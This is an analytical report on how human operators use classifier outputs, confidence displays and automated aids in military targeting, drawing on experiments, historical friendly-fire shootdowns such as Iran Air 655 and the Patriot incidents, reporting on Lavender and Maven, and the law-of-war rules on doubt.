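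One group had no help, another always saw the three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets. The conformal sets contained the correct label about as often as the three-label sets but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels. People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with three-label sets on all three tasks, but they were not always faster than people without help.

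This is good evidence that people can use uncertainty when a display shows it. But Cresswell and colleagues did not compare conformal sets with a single label and its confidence score, the obvious alternative for a targeting screen. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that theory doesn't establish how a person should best use such a set. An analyst who sees {tank, truck} knows which two possibilities to compare, but the set doesn't show which is more likely.

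The trial's calibration and test cases also came from the same source, so it didn't test how well people perform with the sets under distribution shift.

### When would a display help on a targeting screen?

*The analyst needs knowledge that the classifier lacks.* The people who sorted birds could correct the software because they were good at recognising birds. Zhang and colleagues' participants had no comparable advantage. In some versions of their task, participants knew a person's marital status, information the software did not have, but this made no significant difference. The software was 83% accurate without that information and 84% accurate with it, so the extra knowledge was of little use.

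An analyst who sees only a box around a blurred shape has the same poor image as the classifier, so smoke that hides a truck's cab from the classifier also hides it from the analyst. The analyst can add information by checking a second sensor, checking where the vehicle came from, or knowing that a relief convoy is due on that road. A targeting screen should make that information easy to find and show whether the classifier has already used it.

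*Checking the advice has to take less work than doing the task again.* In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to oversee software that had graded 82 test answers. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Specific evidence can shorten the work. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, explanations that pointed to such evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

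Maven's yellow boxes partly meet this condition. An analyst can quickly see whether a box in a sharp image contains a tank, but has to search the whole scene to find a vehicle that the software missed. A heat map saves little effort, because the analyst still has to identify what is under the bright area. A note such as "gun barrel, upper left" is faster to check. The note could help even if the barrel had not influenced the classifier, but it can't rule out a decoy, which may also have a barrel.

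Scores can help an analyst choose which labels to check only if wrong labels tend to score lower than right ones. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong and the analyst has time to examine 30 closely. If 16 of the wrong labels are among the 30 with the lowest scores, the analyst has a chance to catch all 16. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, those 30 will include six wrong labels on average.

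Software can also use its scores to divide the work with a person. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which a model classified the images where its confidence was higher than a person's predicted confidence, and passed the rest to a person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also links dividing the work to better results, but this finding is exploratory too.

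In a targeting system, this arrangement would send low-scoring vehicles to the analyst and let high-scoring ones through with less scrutiny. That is risky in unfamiliar surroundings, where a classifier can give an unknown lorry a high score. Analysts may also be slow to notice the problem, because they may never find out what was in a vehicle that a strike has destroyed. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues told participants after each case whether they had been right, so participants could learn when to trust the software.

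## What changes when there are only seconds to decide?

Most participants in those experiments had no time limit. Someone watching an approaching aircraft or aiming a rifle must decide quickly, and a display that helps an analyst with plenty of time may be useless or harmful under that pressure. In every experiment with a deadline, a person made the final choice, so these experiments all concern decision support.

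### Logic puzzles with a one-minute timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines. Simulated software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

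In the larger of two experiments, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. About half saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero. They could carry on after that, so the timer put pressure on them without cutting them off. Some participants got no advice, some saw it together with the puzzle, and some had to answer first and could then change their answer. A fourth group got a random mixture. In the results, a second-best medicine earns half a point for accuracy, and over-reliance is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants copied:

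| | Accuracy without / with timer | Seconds per puzzle without / with timer | Over-reliance without / with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mixture | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Advice helped more under time pressure. The timer lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points among people without advice, but by only three among those who received advice immediately. The second group also copied far more of the bad recommendations, but the software was right often enough that their average accuracy barely fell. On a targeting screen, the copied mistakes could include attacks on civilian vehicles.

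Under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing advice copied fewer bad recommendations than people who saw it immediately, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. In 20 minutes, they would get through about 22 puzzles instead of 29. A team planning the next day's strikes could take the extra time, but an air defence crew facing a salvo of missiles probably could not.

The effect also depended on the person. Participants who over-relied on the advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half who over-relied most were 55% accurate when they saw the advice immediately and 70% accurate when they had to answer first. The other half did about as well either way and were faster with immediate advice. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an armed force could test its operators and use the results to choose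 their displays.

The evidence on whether deadlines increase over-reliance is mixed. In Swaroop and colleagues' other experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without the timer. Their over-reliance on immediate advice was 56% with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked against the timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues also discuss work by Cao and colleagues, in which people received advice only after giving a first answer. Shortening the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and shortening the time to reconsider that answer usually reduced it.

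Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers, could explain the difference. Hurried people who see the software's answer first may stay with it, while those who have already given their own answer may stay with that. If so, a deadline can make people rely on the software too much or too little, depending on whether its answer appears before or after they give their own.

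### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden in some places. They then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The time limit applied to the first identification, so the experiment tested how people identify aircraft under time pressure more than how they weigh advice under time pressure.

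The researchers told participants either that the algorithm advising them had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time overall. With other factors held constant, the better description raised this rate by only 1.7 percentage points, while harder rounds raised it by 3.5. The description made more difference to people who had done perfectly in practice. They changed about 20% of their answers after advice from an algorithm described as well tested, and 16% when it was described as still being tested.

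Horowitz and Kahn's main conclusion is that automation bias peaks among people who know a little about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after the algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. But the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and willingness to change is only partly a matter of bias.

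Participants also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart with unlimited time have little chance of catching an adviser's mistake in seconds. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, the "well-tested" algorithm was no more accurate than the other. The experiment therefore measured how people react to an adviser's reputation, whereas a confidence score is supposed to show which individual answers deserve trust.

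In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier civilian participants, who were no older than 25 and had attended university. When the algorithm's advice was wrong in an easier round, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of changing their answer to follow it, compared with 18% for the civilians. The paper's headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also include rounds in which the advice was right.

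Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have protected the cadets, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds against the civilians' 52%, and changed their answers less often in general. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy and knowledge of AI. But the civilians had taken part three years earlier and came from nine countries, so training is only one possible cause.

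The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and civilians in 45%. These figures probably overstate distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds and 1,592 civilian rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, so many "rejections" may be cases in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

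The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The result shows that cadets use information about testing, but in this experiment that information was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

### Shooting with an identification aid

Soldiers face the same choice at close range. Combat identification means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is hostile, friendly or neutral. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes two aids that send a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target. A returned signal identifies a friend. If nothing comes back, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment has failed, and the shooter has to decide how much weight to give the missing reply. The study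 tested people with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, to measure whether they relied on it too much or too little.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell shooters how reliable such an aid is. In a simulated combat task, 24 participants used an aid at different levels of reliability, and half of them knew the level. Those who knew it adjusted their reliance more appropriately. The researchers measured this by response bias, a quantity from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets apart from their readiness to shoot:

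$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of enemies the person shoots at, $F$ is the share of friends the person shoots at, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling enemies from friends, and a lower $c$ means the person is more ready to shoot.

Suppose a soldier shoots at 80% of enemies and 20% of friends. After learning that silence nearly always means an enemy, the soldier shoots at 90% of enemies and 35% of friends. The soldier's ability to tell friend from enemy ($d'$) stays at about 1.7, but the threshold for shooting ($c$) falls from 0 to −0.45. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many friends are in the area. Similarly, image analysts using simulated target-recognition software found more real targets when the software was more reliable, but also marked more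 false ones.

Knowing an aid's general reliability can help a soldier set a sensible threshold, but it adds no information about the particular person in the rifle sight. Reliability can also change during a mission, so a briefing beforehand may not be enough. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed the aid's reliability on its display as either a pie chart or a mesh pattern, either combined with the identification or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined the two. This fits the idea that having to look in a second place hurts performance when targets appear briefly.

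*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested 12 US military police soldiers, who fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. The experiment was closer to combat than an online survey is, although the sample was small and the soldiers faced no return fire. It also qualifies Kahn and colleagues' claim to provide the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

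### Pilots with a changing confidence estimate

The nearest experiment to a live confidence score comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied software that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Pilots who know only how reliable such software is overall have little basis for deciding whether to trust it in a given case. McGuirl and Sarter therefore gave some pilots a continually updated estimate of the software's confidence, showing its current level and how it had changed.

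These pilots matched their trust to the software's performance better than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and they had fewer stalls caused by ice. This is encouraging because they were professionals who had to fly while reading the display. An icing encounter lasts long enough for a pilot to notice a falling estimate and reverse a decision. A weapon operator could do the same while tracking a vehicle, but not after firing an unguided round.

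Sarter et al. compared two other kinds of display for icing. A status display reports a condition, such as ice on the tail, while a command display gives an instruction. Both improved pilots' handling of the aircraft when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. In targeting, a status display would show "tank, 0.91" and a command display would show "engage". The finding favours the status display, since no classifier is perfectly reliable.

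### Why deadlines change how people use a score

A confidence score next to a label is one more thing to read, so it saves time only if the operator uses it to skip some checking. Similarly, in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, immediate advice saved time largely because people could copy it instead of solving the puzzle. An operator who skips checks because of a misleading score is over-relying on it.

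An operator with no time to weigh a score of 0.83 can fall back on a cut-off, such as approving everything above 0.80. The shifts in readiness to shoot are consistent with this, though they don't prove that people follow such a rule. A fixed cut-off may be the best an operator can do in a few seconds. But the software can apply the same cut-off itself, so the operator's approval adds little protection against the software's mistakes.

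Rare mistakes are particularly hard to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The software in these experiments was wrong often enough to give participants good reason to stay alert. If a classifier made one mistake in every 500 labels, an operator who handled 20 labels a day would see a mistake about once every 25 days.

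Workload grows with the number of tracks, the objects the system is following. An operator who has 60 seconds to deal with 12 aircraft has an average of 5 seconds for each, including the time to read any score. If the software flags the two aircraft it is least sure of, the operator could spend 30 seconds on each, but only by leaving the other ten unchecked. The puzzle and aircraft experiments presented one case at a time, so they do not measure how quickly decisions get worse as the number of tracks grows.

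### Which format suits a short deadline?

The main ways to show confidence have different weaknesses, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Format | Evidence | Weakness when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Without a deadline, people used calibrated scores sensibly but did not become significantly more accurate. | The operator still has to turn the number into a decision. |
| Colour band | None of the experiments above compared one with a number. | Scores of 0.79 and 0.80 may get different colours, while 0.80 and 0.99 get the same one. |
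| Trend | McGuirl and Sarter found better-calibrated trust among pilots. | It needs repeated readings of the same object. |
| Alert only when uncertain | Occasional prompts have improved the calibration of trust compared with no prompts. | An unfamiliar object with a high score triggers no alert. |
| Explanation | Swaroop and colleagues gave a reason with all advice, so its separate effect is unknown. | The operator has to read it and check it against the image. |

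Showing how a system's confidence changes over time has the best support as an aid for trained people under pressure, but the evidence comes only from research on aircraft icing. This kind of display would suit an operator who tracks an aircraft on radar for half a minute. A soldier who sees someone in a doorway for two seconds needs a simpler signal, close to the point of aim.

Alerts look attractive when there are many tracks because the operator doesn't have to read about most of them. Their main risk is errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because no warning appeared. Horowitz and Kahn's task could not reveal such errors because it tested only whether people followed wrong advice, and it gave them no chance to correct their answers in rounds without advice.

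Showing advice only some of the time can also change how people treat it. Swaroop and colleagues' participants copied more bad recommendations when immediate advice was occasional than when it was constant, but this difference disappeared when they were timed. Testing occasional alerts on unhurried users could therefore mislead a designer about how a crew would respond in an attack.

Explanations are hardest to justify when there are only seconds to decide. Swaroop and colleagues gave people short explanations that were easy to verify because every rule was on the screen. Under time pressure, people still copied 59% of the bad recommendations that came with these explanations.

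### What the experiments leave out

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and most participants were civilians or students. Fear could make people follow a screen more readily or stop looking at it, and the experiments can't show which. Among 22 drone operators who used a hypothetical target identification system, tiredness appeared to alter the effect of their trust in it, but a test lasting 12 or 20 minutes is too short to reproduce the fatigue people feel at the end of a night shift.

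The researchers also decided how often the aids were wrong, which made errors common enough to study. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the researchers had set the aid's reliability, so participants learned the true figure. A crew in the field would have only the figure from past tests, which can be badly wrong in new surroundings.

The same problem affects the most promising display, which shows the trend in the classifier's confidence. A falling trend can warn an operator only if confidence drops when the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier keeps giving an unfamiliar lorry a high score for "tank", the trend stays steady, and an operator who has learned to trust steady readings will have less reason to look again.

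## What do real engagements show?

Crews in combat face danger that experiments leave out, but outsiders seldom learn what was on their screens unless something has gone seriously wrong. The best-documented cases are three shootdowns from before weapons used learned classifiers. In each case, investigators tried to establish what information the system gave the crew, how much time the crew had and what they did. The surviving records limited how much the investigators could establish.

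### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

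The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their position, course and speed, but it could not identify their type. The crew therefore relied partly on IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that queries an aircraft by radio and reads its coded reply. Only military aircraft used Mode II replies, while any aircraft could use Mode III. The Aegis computer received only a Mode III reply, code 6760, from the airliner.

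A separate device, however, briefly showed the identification supervisor a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian and a military airfield. For almost 90 seconds, his device kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield and didn't follow the aircraft. The investigators concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

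The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen. The tag didn't show that it was based on a single reply, or that a colleague who queried the aircraft again had received only Mode III. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the flight schedule and reported no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the airliner was late.

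By Fogarty's count, Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Rogers held his fire when it came within 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had planned to engage. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

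In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers's air warfare adviser passed this on without checking the altitude on his console. The large screen Rogers was watching could not display altitude in real time. Rogers made the decision and turned the firing key himself, so Aegis was a decision-support system in this engagement.

That evening, the ship sent a report that contradicted its own computer tapes:

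| | Tapes, at missile launch | Ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off. One crew member's memory of it at 7,800 feet came from the wreck, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The investigators suggested that the petty officer might have confused range with altitude, or that stress had led him to fit what he saw to the attack he expected. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also saw the aircraft climbing, and their captain judged it no threat, though it wasn't heading for his ship.

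Without the tapes, the official account might still describe a diving fighter. The tapes also showed which buttons operators had pressed at many of the consoles, but not at those of Rogers, his air warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, because the analysts could not extract data from the display system. The tapes therefore don't show what Rogers called up on his own display.

The tapes also do not show how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship already in a fight. Crowe still recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending"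 on the large screen. This would have been a trend display, like the one that later helped pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, and the trend in the computer's data was correct.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and launched in self-defence.

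The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered many such missiles found around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began descending to land. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the Patriot crew had waited, but the symbol they saw did not indicate that the classification might change.

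The crew queried the aircraft and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that its cockpit did not display, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The lack of a reply was already one of the factors that led the software to classify the track as a missile. Anyone who treated it as independent confirmation would have counted the same fact twice. A list of those factors could have helped prevent this mistake.

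The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria and the planning of the aircraft's route. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command officials said that the failed IFF had led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed procedures. Both the inquiry and the officials accepted that the IFF failed, but only the inquiry also blamed the rules that caused this failure to trigger a missile warning.

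The British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and they praised the US Army's cooperation. But the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* lists difficulty in getting US technical data in a format compatible with British systems as one of the reasons for delay.

### The F/A-18 and two accounts of one order

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, near Karbala in Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made both batteries and the command centre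 more confident, and the command centre ordered the batteries to launch two missiles.

Such agreement is good evidence only if the reports' errors are independent. Suppose each of two batteries reports a false missile 1% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will report one together 0.01% of the time, but if a shared fault causes every error, they will do so 1% of the time. The crews would see two matching reports in either case. Ensembles of classifiers have the same weakness when their members are trained on the same images.

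*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of the order to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. He writes that investigators later attributed the false missile track to radar interference. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. An officer at the command centre then ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired.

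If Hawley is right, nobody meant to approve this attack, and the Patriot was acting as an autonomous weapon when it fired. The standby rule gave people a chance to stop the system, but the officer who controlled it either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The most relevant display for this failure would have shown what the order to go to "ready" would do. A more accurate confidence score for the track might have prevented the order, but it could not have shown the order's effect.

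The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Both can be true, since commanders can decline to follow a board's recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and saw hindsight bias in the board's view that the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement.

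The public records do not settle how the order led to the launch or how long the crews had. The Post says that Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq and found that there was "often insufficient data" to determine their exact causes. Its full report is classified.

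The board's public summary reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriots also hit two friendly aircraft, which is one per 20,500 sorties but 18% of the system's 11 engagements. This is an example of the base-rate problem. Very few friendly aircraft set off a false missile warning, but they made up a large share of the engagements because friendly sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

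### What carries over to learned classifiers

Neither Aegis nor the Patriot used a classifier trained on examples. These cases therefore cannot show whether a neural network's scores are calibrated, how it classifies unfamiliar vehicles or whether a heat map reveals its mistakes. They also involved aircraft tracked by radar, not objects in camera images.

The faults in the Patriot's rules were easier to find than a network's would be. The British inquiry could examine the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and recommend narrower ones. Investigators would have to rerun a network on the recorded sensor data. They might then learn which changes to the data alter the label, but still not find a rule to correct.

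The way people treated the output does carry over. On the Vincennes, a doubtful signal became a firm label as it passed from one person to the next. The Defense Science Board reported that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software, which made sense against heavy missile attacks but not among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* adds that once the assumptions behind the automation no longer applied, the operators were unable to question the sensors. Operators would be just as ready to believe a learned classifier used under the same procedures.

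How much people trust a technology depends on more than the technology. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. Hawley makes a similar point about the Patriot alone. Under the first guidance, crews were not supposed to use automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

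In both the Vincennes and Tornado cases, the crew had more use for the evidence behind the label than for a confidence score. On the Vincennes, a score would have had to reflect both the single Mode II reply and the repeated Mode III replies, but the main computer's record of the airliner never included the Mode II reply. The Tornado met every criterion, so a score that measured how well it matched them would have been high.

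### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, rates people using personal data rather than camera images. The investigation *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), written for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with such systems.

According to these officers, Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Early in the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen someone or examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he had typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

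If the sources are right, the only mistake the review could catch was a woman marked as a male militant, and it could not reveal that a man had no link to an armed group. The average error rate of 10% also does not show how often the system was wrong about people just above the cut-off, where mistakes are probably more common. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked in error.

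The Israeli military denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said its systems are tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. The officers' accounts and this denial may differ partly over what to call the software, but they plainly conflict over how carefully people checked its output.

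No published system record settles that conflict. Fortune (2024) reported the allegations from the same investigation, so its article does not confirm them independently. No one has verified how the army measured the error rate, whether 20 seconds was a typical review time, or how many of the listed people the army attacked. Investigators could check the claim about review times against records of when officers opened and approved each file, but those records would not show what an officer was thinking.

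### Iran and Ukraine

There is even less public evidence about newer systems. The Pentagon says it struck 13,000 targets in the 2026 strikes on Iran with help from Maven, a decision-support system. That total doesn't show what an analyst saw before any particular strike, or how long they looked at it.

If one of those strikes hit the wrong building, the total would not help explain why. The detector might have mislabelled the building, an analyst might have used an old intelligence file, or the label might have been right and the weapon missed. To tell these apart, investigators would need the image, the software's output and the record of approval for that strike.

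Three F-15 jets were lost to friendly fire in Kuwait, but it is too early to blame AI or treat the incident as evidence about it until investigators establish what happened. Despite its title, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* leaves open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery shot the jets down, and whether the jets failed to answer identification friend or foe (IFF) queries or the other side failed to recognise the replies.

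The evidence considered so far on Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack is TAF Drones' claim about the precision of its own module. A video of a successful hit would show that a drone reached an object, but not whether a person or the software had picked that object, or what the drone would have done if a civilian truck had driven past. Judging the guidance would require results from every launch, including misses and drones that never regained contact.

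### How much can a few failures prove?

These cases became known because they went wrong or because insiders complained. When a crew correctly ignores a false warning, there is no public inquiry. The day before the airliner's loss, USS Halsey warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without engaging it, which gets only a line in the Vincennes investigation. Without a count of such encounters, we cannot tell from the shootdowns how often people catch a system's errors, or whether a different display would help them catch more.

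Automation also helped defend coalition forces against missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Hawley, who criticizes automatic mode, accepts that such engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step. Removing the automation could have saved two aircraft but let missiles through.

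Even for a single case, investigators may disagree about the cause or have reasons to prefer one. An admiral from the command responsible for US forces in the Gulf led the Vincennes investigation. He found no culpable conduct by US personnel and held that Iran shared responsibility, although he lacked the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the way armed forces buy software makes accidents more likely when operators can comment on a system only in its final tests, too late to change the design. An inquiry that covers only the last seven minutes before an accident would miss such problems in procurement.

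Standards of blame also vary. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, misidentified two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down. Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", whereas Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently. Janes quotes the Navy as attributing the incident to a lack of joint training, strike group cohesion and, aboard the cruiser, "forceful backup", which means crew members speaking up when they see a mistake. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) says officials considered the incident preventable despite constant missile and drone threats.

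A few failures are enough to disprove a general claim, such as that a human decision-maker will always catch a wrong label. They can also reveal kinds of failure that no experiment included, such as an order to get ready that results in a missile launch. They cannot show that confidence scores or explanations would have prevented the deaths, because no crew in the three shootdowns is known to have had either.

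## How certain must an attacker be under the law?

When Captain Rogers fired on the Iranian airliner in 1988, he had reports that it was a fighter and a warning that it might be a commercial flight. The law of war has rules for this kind of doubt, but none of them sets a numerical threshold for certainty. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

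### Doubt, verification and legal review

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a house, a school or another normally civilian object for military action must presume that it isn't.

Read literally, Article 52(3) covers only doubt about how an object is used, whereas a classifier that can't tell a tank from a truck leaves doubt about what the object is. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) treats it as self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects, so this gap in the wording probably matters little.

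Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Schmitt and Schauss report that the drafters preferred it to "reasonable", which some of them found too subjective.

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

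The United States is not a party to the Protocol. States outside it are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as legally required:

| Rule | Status for states outside the Protocol |
|---|---|
| No attacks on civilians or civilian objects | Binding as custom |
| Feasible precautions (Article 57) | Generally accepted as custom |
| Presumption for persons in doubt (Article 50(1)) | Widely accepted, but disputed |
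| Presumption for objects in doubt (Article 52(3)) | More disputed |
| Legal review (Article 36) | The article itself binds only parties |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards legal reviews as critical for every state because they show whether its forces can obey the rules that bind them.

### How Britain and the United States read the doubt rule

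Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998 but attached its own interpretation of the rule. Under its military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The manual adds that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss point out that this makes the permitted level of doubt depend partly on military needs. Protecting troops is a weaker reason to fire when the weapon has no crew, unless the suspected target threatens soldiers nearby.

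The US Law of War Manual originally rejected any legal duty to presume civilian status, partly out of concern that a presumption would increase the risk to civilians, but it did forbid attacks based on hypothetical or speculative grounds. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the manual to recognise a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post on West Point's legal blog Articles of War, quotes the new text, which calls the presumption the "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgment. No later revision appears to have changed this.

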